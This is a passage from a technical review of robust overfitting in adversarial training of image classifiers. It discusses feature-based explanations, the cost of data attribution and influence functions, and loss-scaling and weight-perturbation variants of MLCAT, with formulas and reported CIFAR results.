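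The run without perturbations could therefore lose robustness for a reason that has little to do with robust overfitting. As more images fall below the threshold, the trainer attacks fewer images, and the network may start to lose the robustness it gained earlier. The results at 0/255 are consistent with this explanation. At the last checkpoint, accuracy on unperturbed test images was 86.71%, compared with 83.87% at the usual budget, while AutoAttack accuracy was almost five points lower.

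Some evidence suggests that this dilution need not do much damage. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* reports 40.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack when the trainer attacked only a quarter of each batch, favouring images with small margins. Accuracy was 38.02% when the trainer attacked every image and 30.23% when it attacked a random quarter. Leaving images unperturbed lowered accuracy when the trainer chose them at random, but apparently not when the network already classified most of them with a comfortable margin. Asante and colleagues, who attack 20% to 30% of each batch, also report robust accuracy at least comparable to that of other methods.

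The method differs from factor ablation in how much each image counts, however. Its objective is:

$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

B is the number of images in the batch, S is the quarter that the trainer attacks, and λ sets the weight of the natural loss. Because the first average covers only the attacked images, each of them counts four times as much as it would in an average over the whole batch. The adversarial loss therefore keeps its influence on training even though most images are unperturbed. The selection also begins after two epochs instead of 100, and the results include no best-last gaps. The results weaken the dilution explanation for the run without perturbations, but they don't rule it out.

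### The feature-generalisation account

Yu and colleagues explain robust overfitting in terms of features, the patterns in an image that help to predict its label. A frog's outline is a feature, and so is a faint texture that happens to be common in frog photographs. A feature is robust if it still indicates the right class after any perturbation within the budget. Adversarial training is supposed to make the network rely on robust features, because the attack keeps making the non-robust ones misleading.

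Yu and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust or fragile depends on the state of the network, and that this state differs between training and test images. A network that has seen a frog photograph a hundred times may resist attacks on a texture in it, but not on the same texture in a new photograph. The texture then counts as robust in training and fragile in testing. The 2023 version of their paper calls such features "non-effective".

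The network becomes more robust on its training images than on test images. Its training perturbations are computed for those training images, so they no longer push it towards features that would be robust to attacks on new images. Its features then generalise less well, and further training repeats the cycle, widening the gap in robustness. In the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues attribute the loss of generalisation to the perturbations themselves.

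This seems to conflict with the factor ablation experiments. If perturbations on small-loss examples spoil useful features, removing the perturbations should break the cycle, and enlarging them should speed it up. In the experiments, removing them made overfitting slightly worse and enlarging them reduced it.

Yu and colleagues' best reply would draw on their view that very large perturbation budgets reduce overfitting by keeping training and test robustness closer together. On this view, the size of a perturbation matters less than whether it is strong enough to challenge the network in its current state. A budget of 16/255 is challenging even on an image that the network handles well at 8/255. Removing the perturbation has the opposite effect, because the network can then fit the image very easily, including any fragile features in it.

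The reply removes the contradiction, but it attributes the harm to the difference between how well the network handles training images and how well it handles new ones, rather than to the images or the perturbations themselves. This is close to the simpler explanation that the network fits some training images too closely, since discarding small-loss examples and attacking them harder both limit the fit.

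The account can also explain opposite results. Researchers have found that extra training data sometimes relieves robust overfitting and sometimes does not. Yu and colleagues explain that extra data helps if it narrows the gap between training and test robustness, or if its features outweigh the non-effective ones, and otherwise fails. That may be true, but it gives no way to predict the result before training the network.

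*On robust overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) provides independent evidence that the perturbations change as overfitting begins. Tian and Mao saved checkpoints during adversarial training and used each one to perturb both the training and the test images. They then trained a new network from random weights on each perturbed training set, without further attacks, and tested it on the matching perturbed test set. On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting appeared. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where adversarial training did not overfit, the error stayed low throughout.

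Since each new network starts from scratch, the rise can't come from anything the original network's weights had memorised, except through the perturbations. Tian and Mao also measured how differently the attack treats almost identical copies of an image:

$$\gamma(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho, \rho'} \big\| Q(x + \rho) - Q(x + \rho') \big\|_2^2$$

Q(x) is the image the attack produces from x, and ρ and ρ′ are two random shifts within the budget. This quantity, the local dispersion, grew during training even though the perturbed images moved closer to the originals. Tian and Mao suspect that the boundary between classes becomes more convoluted as the network memorises its training images, so the best direction for an attack varies more from point to point.

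If they are right, memorisation changes the perturbations at first, although the changed perturbations could then make matters worse, as the cycle requires. The rise in error may also overstate how harmful the late perturbations are. The attack uses the true label, even on test images, so consistent perturbations from an early checkpoint could give the new network a clue to the class. This would fit the error of 3.6%, which is slightly below the roughly 4% that ordinary training reaches on unperturbed images. As the perturbations become less consistent, the clue would weaken and the error would rise.

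### Adding a perturbation in the opposite direction

To test their account directly, Yu and colleagues deliberately created a difference between training and test robustness. They added a second perturbation to the training images, in the opposite direction to the attack, so that it would tend to lower the loss. In the 2024 version's appendix, they did this from epoch 25 or 75 to epoch 100, with budgets of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, in units of 1/255. Robust test accuracy fell when they included the extra perturbation.

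In another set of runs, they steadily increased the size of the added perturbation over the same epochs, and they report that this simulated robust overfitting. The added perturbation ended by epoch 100, when the learning rate is first cut, so the simulated overfitting did not require the cut that *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* identifies as the trigger for the usual kind.

To check whether any change to the training images would make the network less robust, Yu and colleagues also replaced the extra perturbation with random noise of the same budget. Robust test accuracy did not fall in the same way, so the direction of the added perturbation matters, not only its size.

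Another explanation, which the control does not rule out, is that the added perturbation cancels part of the training attack. For example, the attack might be able to raise a pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. If the trainer first lowers that value by 4 steps, the attack can raise it to only 4 steps above the original. If the trainer first lowers it by 8, the attack can only restore the original. The network would then be training against a weaker attack than the one in the test, so it would probably be less robust.

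Random noise would cancel little of the attack, because its direction is unrelated to the attack's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In a linear classifier that gives them equal importance, noise that randomly moves every value up or down by 8 steps would typically offset or reinforce the attack by about 1/√3072, or 2%. A perturbation of the same size in exactly the opposite direction would offset all of it. The random-noise control would therefore have given the same result even if cancellation were the whole explanation.

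Tao and colleagues studied a similar manipulation as a way to sabotage someone else's adversarial training. They computed loss-lowering perturbations with a separate, slightly robust network and added them to the whole training set before training began. The victim then trained an 18-layer network on the altered CIFAR-10 images with the usual attack:

| Training images | Training budget | Unperturbed test images (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
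|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| With loss-lowering perturbations | 8/255 | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |
| With loss-lowering perturbations | 14/255 | 80.00 | 52.92 | 48.63 |

The altered images lowered the network's PGD-20 accuracy by about 13 points, and a larger training budget more than reversed that drop. Cancellation would produce this result, because a stronger attack can overcome the added perturbation with budget left over.

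Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model with two classes. One feature is strongly related to the class and survives attack, while many others are weakly related to it and don't. Suppose that, in a typical example, each weak feature points towards the right class with a strength of 1, and the attack budget is 2. The attack lowers the feature's strength to 1 − 2 = −1, which makes it misleading, so the classifier learns to ignore it. If someone first adds 2 to the feature in the training data, its strength under attack is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the classifier learns to use it. On an unaltered test example, the attack still lowers the strength to −1.

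In this model, the trainer needs a budget of 3 to reduce the altered feature's strength to 0. More generally, Tao and colleagues prove that doubling the budget is always enough to protect against such manipulation.

The model partly supports both explanations of the added-perturbation experiment. The extra perturbation cancels the attack, and the network learns features that seem robust in training but fail in testing, much as Yu and colleagues suppose. It is still uncertain whether anything similar happens in normal adversarial training, where nobody adds a helpful perturbation. The experiment shows that an artificial difference between training and test images can reproduce the symptoms of robust overfitting, but not that the natural difference causes it.

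A better control would compare the extra perturbation with a smaller attack budget. If lowering the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 between epochs 25 and 100 harmed robust test accuracy as much as adding an opposite perturbation of 4/255, cancellation would be enough to explain the harm.

### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) suggests more specifically what the network loses late in training. Some features belong to one class, such as a deer's antlers, while others are shared by several, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network rule out a frog, but doesn't help it tell a car from a truck. The researchers found that networks rely increasingly on shared features until about the best checkpoint, then stop using many of them as robust overfitting sets in.

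They measured this from the last layer of the network, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features. For every class, they recorded how much each feature contributes to the score of attacked test images in that class, and averaged these contributions into a vector A. They then compared the vectors of different classes:

$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max\left(\frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|},\; 0\right)$$

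The fraction is the cosine similarity of classes i and j, which is 1 if they use the features in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive similarities, so with ten classes it can be at most 90. The table shows it for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three budgets:

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, last | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
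|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At the usual budget, CAS fell by almost two thirds between the best and last checkpoints. With larger budgets, the network learned fewer shared features and later lost fewer of them, and its robust accuracy also fell less. At a budget of 2/255, where overfitting is mild, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed in their use of shared features. The decline also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and with a vision transformer.

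The proposed explanation involves both the loss and the labels. A wheel on a car raises the score for "truck" as well as for "car". While the loss is large, this matters little compared with the benefit of ruling out the other classes. Once the loss is low, the remaining probability on "truck" is one of the few things left to reduce, because the label assigns all the probability to "car". The network can reduce it by relying less on wheels, although wheels would have helped it classify attacked images it has not seen.

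The researchers support this with a model of three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. The score for class i is:

$$f_i = w_1 x_{E,i} + w_2 \,(x_{C,j} + x_{C,k})$$

Here x_E is the class's own feature, the two x_C terms are its shared features, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights that training chooses. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimises the score of the strongest wrong class minus that of the right one, under attack and with a penalty on large weights. The average of this difference is:

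$$-\,w_1(\mu - 2\varepsilon) \;-\; w_2\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\Big)$$

Training gives a feature positive weight only if its bracket is positive. The bracket for shared features is smaller by σ/√π because each one separates the right class from only one of the two wrong classes, and the weaker of the right class's two shared features determines which wrong class comes closest. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the bracket is 0.20 for the class's own feature and about −0.08 for the shared ones, so training keeps the first and drops the others. Yet the researchers prove that increasing the weight on the shared features, up to the weight on the class's own feature, makes a correct answer under attack more likely.

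The model shows how minimising the adversarial loss can discard useful features. It describes the end result of training for a given budget, so it doesn't explain why a network would first learn these features and then drop them; the evidence for that sequence comes from the measurements.

In Yu and colleagues' account, the network learns features that fail on new images, whereas in the 2025 paper's account it gives up features that would have worked. Both could happen together, and in the 2025 account the network is also expected to memorise training images in the late stage.

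If the network drops shared features during training, that would explain all three factor ablation runs, even if neither the images nor the perturbations are harmful in themselves. Ordinary adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on small-loss examples, and the network can lower it further by dropping shared features. Removing only the perturbations leaves the labels unchanged and makes low losses even easier to reach. Removing the examples altogether eliminates most of the benefit of dropping those features. A stronger attack on small-loss examples would keep their losses higher, which might preserve shared features. However, networks trained at 16/255 on every image have low CAS, which suggests that a stronger attack could also make shared features harder to learn.

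The researchers also found that networks trained without attacks had a CAS that barely changed late in training and was much lower than that of adversarially trained networks. The comparison is not exact, because CAS for the networks trained without attacks was measured on unperturbed images. But if ordinary training makes little use of shared features, training a robust network on unperturbed small-loss photographs could make it use those features less, which may help explain the result of the run without perturbations.

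The evidence on labels supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained a network partly on the predictions of another network, which can give "truck" some probability for a photograph of a car, CAS was similar at the best and last checkpoints, and the trained network overfitted less. The photographs and the attack budget were unchanged, so in this case changing the training target alone made a difference.

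## Why are harmful perturbations hard to identify directly?

The direct way to identify a harmful perturbation is to take it out of training and see whether the finished network is more robust. *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, the 2024 version of a follow-up paper by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), calls it "generally intractable" to find exactly which perturbations do harm, and uses a fixed loss threshold as an indirect test instead. It gives no proof and no estimate of the computation needed. "Intractable" usually means that no efficient algorithm exists, but here it probably means only that the search takes too much computation in practice. That is true of the direct method, but less clearly true of some recent ones.

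### A definition of harm

Whether a perturbation is harmful depends on what would have happened without it. If R is the final network's robust accuracy on images it has not trained on, the harm done by the perturbation of image i in epoch t is:

$$H(i,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \text{ without the perturbation}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R \text{ with it}\big]$$

Each average covers training runs with different random starting weights and image orders. The perturbation is harmful if H is positive. Feldman's memorisation score is a similar comparison but measures accuracy on the training image itself, so a network can memorise an image that does no harm.

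Training without a perturbation can mean using the unperturbed photograph at that step or skipping the photograph. The two had very different effects in factor ablation.

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) use almost the same definition for ordinary training. They remove one example from one training step, continue with the same later batches, and measure the change in held-out loss at the end. In adversarial training, the later batches would contain the same photographs but different perturbations.

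### Why one perturbation is hard to isolate

Suppose the trainer skips one attacked frog image in epoch 120. The weights are then slightly different, so the attack computes slightly different perturbations for the next batch, which change the weights again. By epoch 200, the runs with and without the skip may differ in millions of perturbations. All of these differences result from skipping the frog, so H has to include them, but H is then no longer a property of one perturbation alone.

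The effect of training on a perturbation can also wear off quickly. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane, using PGD with a budget of 0.1. After epoch 116, the network's decision boundary fit the perturbed points from that epoch, but after just this one further pass through the data, the network made more errors on the perturbed points from epoch 115.

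Their remedy, MemLoss, keeps the perturbed image x″ from the previous epoch and adds a term to the TRADES objective:

$$\beta' \, D\big(f_w(x) \,\|\, f_w(x'')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x'')\big)$$

D is again the difference between two predictions, and p_y is the probability of the true class. The last factor gives more weight to old perturbations that still fool the network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.84% to 49.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.98% to 24.24% on CIFAR-100.

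The toy problem shows forgetting in only one pair of epochs, and the improvement on real images could come from training on more perturbed images per update. If forgetting is nevertheless common, a perturbation that does damage in epoch 115 may make no difference by epoch 200, and one that looks useless in epoch 116 may be worth keeping.

Training loss can't distinguish harmful examples, because training lowers their loss too. The harm appears only on held-out images, and each training image probably contributes very little to it. In the 2024 results of Yu and colleagues, PGD-20 accuracy under ordinary adversarial training fell 7.82 points between the best and last checkpoints. If all 50,000 training images contributed equally, each would account for about 0.00016 points. One test image out of 10,000 accounts for 0.01 points, so about 64 training images would have to be removed to correct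 a single test prediction.

Chance differences between runs are much larger than the average effect of one image. The final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 points over five runs, so one run with an image and one without it would typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance. Reducing the random error to the size of the average effect would take about 1.6 million runs of each kind. The harm is unlikely to be spread evenly across images, though, and an image 100 times as harmful as the average would need only about 160 runs of each kind.

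The effect of removing one image can also depend on which others remain in the training set. If two nearly identical photographs of the same frog do the same damage, removing either one changes little, so both have an H close to zero even if removing both would help. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out measures, along with sensitivity to randomness in retraining. Testing every group is infeasible because 50,000 images have 2^50,000 subsets.

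### What a direct search would cost

A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 uses 50,000 × 200 = 10 million perturbed examples. Yu and colleagues report 147.7 seconds per epoch for the 18-layer network on one GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card, or about 8.2 hours per run. Scoring n training examples by leaving each one out requires training n + 1 networks, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022).

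The table applies these figures to several experiments. For single perturbed examples, it assumes that the experimenter restarts from a saved copy of the network and repeats only the remaining epochs.

| What the experimenter leaves out | Number of runs | GPU-hours | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image, for a whole run | 50,000 | 410,000 | 47 years |
| Each perturbed example, once | 10 million, half length on average | 41 million | 4,700 years |
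| Each perturbed example after epoch 100, once | 5 million, quarter length on average | 10 million | 1,200 years |
| A random 30% of the images, each time | 4,000 | 23,000 | 2.6 years |

Retraining the model once without each image is possible, and would take 1,000 such cards about 17 days. But the results would be nearly useless, because one run per image is far too few to distinguish a small effect from chance. They would also measure each image's effect over the whole of training, not the effect of a single perturbation.

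### Scores from random subsets

The 4,000-run experiment is how Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation for CIFAR-100. One set of runs scores all the images at once, and also shows how each training image affects accuracy on other images. For the effect of one training image on one test image, Feldman and Zhang prove that the mean squared error after t runs is at most:

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

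Here p is the share of images kept or the share left out, whichever is smaller. With p = 0.3 and t = 4,000, the typical error on one test image is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

The random error would be much smaller for accuracy over the whole test set, but still too large. If run-to-run variation were again 0.14 points, comparing the roughly 2,800 runs that include an image with the 1,200 that don't would leave an error of about 0.005 points. This is about 30 times the average effect calculated above, so the method could find only unusually harmful images. The method also assumes that an image has much the same effect on a network trained on 70% of the data as on one trained on all of it.

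*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* reuses memorisation scores from ordinary training to save computation. The researchers trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with and without the atypical images (those with high scores). At the end of training, robust accuracy on typical test images was 52% without the atypical images and 44% with all of them. The researchers suspect that the harmful atypical images look like members of another class, such as a plate that resembles an apple.

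Removing the atypical images is a counterfactual test, and it shows that they are harmful as a group. Removing training data would normally lower accuracy, but here accuracy rose by eight points. This gain applies only to typical test images, and it does not show which atypical images are responsible or whether their perturbations are. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes another use of memorisation scores in adversarial training. Luo and Li limit the influence of images with high scores to reduce privacy leaks while preserving robustness.

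### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a training example without retraining. For a training example z and a held-out example z′, the estimated rise in loss on z′ is, up to a constant:

$$I(z,z') = \nabla_w \ell(z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w \ell(z)$$

The two gradients measure how each example's loss changes with the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Its inverse converts z's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if z were removed from the training set.

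The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both conditions. An early success used a network with only 2,600 parameters, but Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were sensitive in more complex networks. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that small changes to the training data can also reorder the most influential examples. This is a particular concern in adversarial training, where the attack changes the data in every epoch.

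Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *MUter*, adapted influence functions to adversarial training. They wanted to delete a person's data from a trained network on request, which requires an estimate of what the network would be like without it. The usual Hessian treats perturbations as fixed, so they replaced it with a "total Hessian":

$$D_{ww}\ell = \partial_{ww}\ell \;-\; \partial_{w\delta}\ell \,\big(\partial_{\delta\delta}\ell\big)^{-1} \partial_{\delta w}\ell$$

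The first term is the ordinary curvature with respect to the weights, w. The second corrects for how the best perturbation, δ, changes with the weights. This dependence makes a single perturbation hard to isolate.

On CIFAR-10, MUter removed one image in 3.8 seconds, compared with 5,224 seconds for retraining, and its weights were closer to the retrained network's than those produced by other methods. However, only the last layer could change in this experiment. Feldman and Zhang had tried estimating memorisation from the last layer alone, and this failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorisation happens in earlier layers. MUter's accuracy in the last layer is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work for robust overfitting.

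The correction also assumes that the worst perturbation moves smoothly as the weights change. With a small budget, PGD pushes many pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, where they stay for a while and then may jump to the opposite edge.

Even a perfect influence function of this kind would not account for when an example was used in training. It depends only on the final network, so it gives two copies of an example the same score even if one was used in epoch 90 and the other in epoch 180. Timing matters here because the transformed small-loss examples seem to do their harm mainly after the first learning-rate cut.

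### Following the effect of one update

A simpler estimate uses the weights at the moment of training. An update on one attacked image, with learning rate η, changes the held-out robust loss L by approximately:

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \; \nabla_w L \cdot \nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

The update also lowers the loss on held-out images if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. For example, if a network has two weights, the held-out gradient is (2, 1) and the training image's gradient is (−1, 0.5), then the dot product of the gradients is −1.5. With η = 0.01, the update raises the held-out loss by about 0.015.

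Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, use this product to score training examples by their effect on attacked held-out examples. They developed the score for ordinary training and compute it from the final network. They trust its sign more than its size, and warn that the score can fail on a poorly trained network. They also warn that adding scores from many checkpoints can cancel opposite effects. An image that helps early in training and harms later could have a total near zero.

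*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* also compares gradients, but to choose which images to attack. One of its selection rules favours images whose natural-loss gradient matches the batch average. Such a match can't reveal robust overfitting, because an update can improve the model on the whole training batch and still harm it on held-out images.

The product gives only the immediate effect of an update. Wang and colleagues estimate what remains of it at the end of training, by multiplying the example's gradient by a factor for every later step k:

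$$\eta_t \, \nabla_w \ell(z')^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla_w \ell(z)$$

Here t is the step at which the network trains on z, T is the total number of steps, and H_k is the Hessian for batch k. If η_k H_k were the single number 0.01, the effect would shrink to 0.004% of its size after 1,000 steps, which is less than three epochs with batches of 128. If it were −0.01, the effect would grow about 21,000-fold. Small errors in the curvature can therefore greatly change the estimated effect.

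This estimate matches the definition of H(i, t) most closely because it scores a single use of an example. But Wang and colleagues keep later training data fixed, so adversarial training would also need something like MUter's correction for changing perturbations.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), the most accurate recent method, treats the entire training run as one long calculation. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how the final loss on a test image would respond to a small change in each weight. It also fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the data, which removes chance differences between runs, so the result describes one particular network rather than an average over many.

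The method was tested on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by removing random sets of 1% of the training images and retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

One such calculation takes about as much compute as training and usually covers a single test image. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that it can handle any weighted combination of test losses just as easily. Studying robust overfitting requires only the average robust loss on held-out images, so in principle one calculation could score all 50,000 training images. The method adds up contributions from individual training steps, so keeping these separate could give a score for each of the 10 million perturbed examples.

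If this method worked for adversarial training, a computation that would take decades would take a few days at most, and "generally intractable" would no longer be a fair description. But the method requires smooth training, in which a small change to an example's weight has a predictable effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although one can often build a smooth version. Adversarial training is probably even less smooth, since Dong and colleagues measured abrupt changes in its gradients.

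PGD's sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so differentiating through it gives zero. The calculation would then treat each perturbation as if it didn't depend on the weights. A smoother attack would avoid this, but the scores would describe a slightly different kind of adversarial training. The experimenter would also have to measure harm by robust loss, because accuracy changes in jumps too.

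### When a proxy counts as identification

If altering 20,000 small-loss examples eliminates robust overfitting, that doesn't show which of them were harmful. Perhaps only 2,000 were, and the other 18,000 examples below the loss threshold were harmless. Or the choice of examples may have hardly mattered, as with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which treats every example.

Yu and colleagues infer that harmful perturbations are concentrated in the small-loss data, because robust accuracy peaked at an intermediate threshold. The experiment measured how well a treatment worked at different settings, but it did not estimate the harm done by any particular perturbation.

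A small loss identifies harmful examples only if removing small-loss examples raises held-out robust accuracy more than removing the same number of other examples, with the average training loss held at the same level. The loss threshold should also miss few harmful examples, so removing more examples from above it should bring little further benefit. The experimenter would need to choose the threshold on one set of held-out images and measure the benefit on another.

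Sindlinger and colleagues ran a comparable check on influence functions for language models. They removed all the training sentences with a particular grammatical feature, or all those stating a particular fact, and confirmed that a model trained without them did worse on that feature or fact. They then tested whether influence scores could pick out the removed sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the feature or fact.

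For robust overfitting, an experimenter could retrain without the 500 small-loss images that have the worst estimated harm scores and, separately, without 500 random small-loss images. With five runs of each and the variation that Yu and colleagues report, a difference of about 0.25 points would be hard to attribute to chance. It would mean that the scores identify harmful images more precisely than the loss threshold does.

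## What happens when small-loss examples are made harder instead of removed?

Data ablation stops robust overfitting but leaves the network fewer images to learn from. Yu and colleagues wanted to keep the small-loss images because adversarial training already needs far more data than ordinary training to do well on new images. Their alternative, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every example and raises the loss on those below the threshold. Both versions they built nearly eliminate the fall in robust accuracy, but only one produces a robust network.

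MLCAT attacks each batch as usual and then minimises:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \begin{cases} \ell_i & \text{if } \ell_i \ge \ell_{\min} \\ S(\ell_i) & \text{if } \ell_i < \ell_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Large-loss examples keep their usual loss, and S is whatever adjustment the trainer makes to the loss of small-loss examples. The procedure is data ablation if S returns 0 and ordinary adversarial training if S returns the loss unchanged.

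Raising the number S returns does not by itself change what the network learns. Adding 1 to every small loss, for example, would leave the weight updates unchanged, because they depend on the gradient of the loss and not on its value.

### Loss scaling

The first version of MLCAT multiplies each small loss by ℓ_min/ℓ, so that it equals the threshold:

$$S(\ell_i) = \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\cdot \ell_i = \ell_{\min}$$

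Taken literally, this is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the method would again be data ablation. Loss scaling differs from ablation only if the trainer holds the coefficient ℓ_min/ℓ fixed while computing the gradient. Yu and colleagues evidently do this, since they describe loss scaling as training on small-loss examples with a larger learning rate.

The effect is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. Multiplying by the coefficient gives:

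$$\frac{\ell_{\min}\,(1-p)}{-\ln p}$$

With a threshold of 1.5, this is 1.08 at p = 0.5 and 1.49 at p = 0.99. Without scaling, the sizes are 0.5 and 0.01. For the batch of five images used earlier, the gradients are:

| Probability of true class | Loss | Data ablation | Ordinary training | Loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
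| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With loss scaling, the image that the network already classifies best has the most influence on training, rather than the one it gets most wrong, as in ordinary training. Loss scaling still trains the network to give the true class a higher probability.

The scaled gradient is also the gradient of ℓ_min × ln ℓ, so the trainer is in effect minimising the logarithm of each small loss. Ordinary training gains little from reducing a loss that is already near zero, since halving a loss of 0.02 lowers the total by only 0.01. Under loss scaling, every halving lowers the objective by 1.5 × ln 2, or about 1.04, however small the loss already is. This is almost the opposite of data ablation, which stops training from pushing losses below a threshold.

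Yu and colleagues say that the larger learning rate prevents the network from fitting these examples. That could happen if the steps are large enough to overshoot and keep undoing the fit, but the objective does not reward a looser fit.

### Perturbing the weights

The second version makes the small-loss examples harder by temporarily making the network worse at them. It finds the direction in which changing the weights would most increase their total loss, and sets the length of the change to a small fraction γ of the length of the weights:

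$$v = \nabla_w \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\ell_i \le \ell_{\min}]\;\ell_i, \qquad v \leftarrow \gamma\,\frac{\|w\|}{\|v\|}\,v, \qquad S(\ell_i) = \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

The trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights w + v but applies it to the original weights w, so the shift does not stay in the network.

If the shift lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.60, the gradient on that class's logit grows from 0.05 to 0.40, so the image has more influence than in ordinary training. But the gradient can never exceed 1, whereas loss scaling allows up to 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

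To a first approximation, the shift raises the total small loss by γ‖w‖ times the norm of that loss's gradient. Training at the shifted weights therefore also penalises large gradients, favouring weights where a small change raises this loss only slightly. The shift does not guarantee that every small loss reaches ℓ_min, because v raises their total but may not raise each one.

The idea comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed as a second attack on top of the usual one:

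$$\min_w \max_{v} \; \sum_{i} \ell_i(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for each layer } l$$

Here ℓ_i(w + v) is the adversarial loss on image i at the shifted weights.

The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights because their absolute size means little. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged.

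Wu and colleagues had noticed that the loss becomes increasingly sensitive to changes in the weights once robust overfitting begins. Their 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, reached its best checkpoint at epoch 103. Until then, moving the weights in a random direction barely raised the adversarial loss, but afterwards it raised the loss steeply. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

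Shifting the weights in random directions during training worked less well than AWP. Random shifts flattened the loss noticeably only when γ was at least 0.6, and shifts that large reduced robust accuracy. AWP improved robust accuracy with a γ between 0.001 and 0.01, and added only about 8% to the training time.

Robust weight perturbation, which Yu and colleagues published in the same year as MLCAT, also shifts the weights to raise small losses. It rechecks the losses after each step and stops shifting the weights when no loss is below the threshold, c_min.

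| Method | Losses that the shift raises | Steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | all | one, by default |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | those at or below ℓ_min | one |
| Robust weight perturbation | those at or below c_min, rechecked at each step | up to ten |

Early in training, nearly all losses are above c_min, so the extra steps add little computation. Robust accuracy improved as the number of steps increased, but levelled off between seven and ten.

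### Robustness under two attacks

The table gives results that Yu and colleagues report for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The comparison with AWP covers only CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | PGD-20, best (%) | PGD-20, last (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
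| CIFAR-10 | Weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |
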